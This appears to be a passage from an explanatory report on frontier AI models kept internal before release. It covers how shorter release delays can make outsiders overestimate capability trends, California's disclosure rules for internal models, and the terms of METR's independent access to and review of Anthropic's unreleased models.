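| Anthropic's models of 15 July, to METR's review | 113 days | 29 AECI points | 9.0 points |

These comparisons are rough because ECI and AECI points are not equal and the yearly rates are averages over longer periods. But they suggest that six weeks in 2026 could matter about as much to a forecaster as seven months in 2022.

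A developer may also never release the model that outsiders are waiting for. Anthropic's loss record of 4 December included a model from August that was still private more than three months later. Anthropic may release it eventually, or it may be a checkpoint used only to build or test a better model.

Changes in the delay between training and release can also distort a trend that outsiders fit to release dates. Suppose a developer gains 15 points a year and, over one year, cuts this delay from four months to one. Two models released 12 months apart then finished training 15 months apart, so the second scores almost 19 points higher. An outsider would see progress 25% faster than before, although development had not sped up. Using METR's dates for internal availability avoids most of this error.

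### Disclosure rules

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act partly covers internal models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model to others, but they do not have to announce that they have finished training one or publish its scores.

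Public information about unreleased models depends mostly on voluntary agreements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic explained that it can't publish some safety-relevant information, such as commercially sensitive details of compute and training, so it wants evaluators to examine that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

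In the November assessment, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.
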